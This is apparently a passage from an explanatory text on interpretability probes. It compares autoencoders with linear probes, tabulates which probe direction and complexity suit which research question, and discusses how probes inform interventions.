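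Even if an autoencoder found a network's correct features, they might offer little advantage over a linear probe, which can already combine activations in any proportions. These results therefore don't show that autoencoders fail to find those features. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight autoencoder designs and found that the newer ones performed only slightly better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

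### Choosing a probe

Whether a probe is suitable depends on what the researcher wants to know. Ivanova and colleagues draw on neuroscience to recommend the probe's direction (encoding or decoding) and level of complexity for each of five kinds of question.

| Question | Direction | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Can the activations predict the feature at all? | Decoding | Any |
| Which set of features matches the activations better? | Encoding | Any, if the sets are comparable |
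| Which activity should an intervention change? | Either | Any |
| Could the next stage easily use the feature? | Decoding | No more than the next stage could compute |
| How does the network arrange the feature? | Either | As simple as possible |

A monitor for harmful requests belongs in the first row. It needs to give correct warnings, and it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information or whether the probe is linear. Barez and colleagues accept probes for this kind of early detection, but advise against using them to judge whether a model is safe or aligned.

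Whether an encoding model or a decoder is more useful for planning an intervention depends on how the network distributes the information. An encoding model can identify single units that respond strongly to a feature, which a researcher can then switch off. If the information is spread across a layer, a decoder can find the directions in activation space to change.

The probe's simplicity matters most in the last row, because there the form of the probe is the hypothesis about how the network arranges the feature. A linear probe that succeeds on new kinds of input supports the claim that the network arranges the feature linearly, which is specific and fairly surprising for a highly nonlinear network. A large nonlinear probe with the same score would support a much weaker claim, since it could succeed with almost any arrangement.
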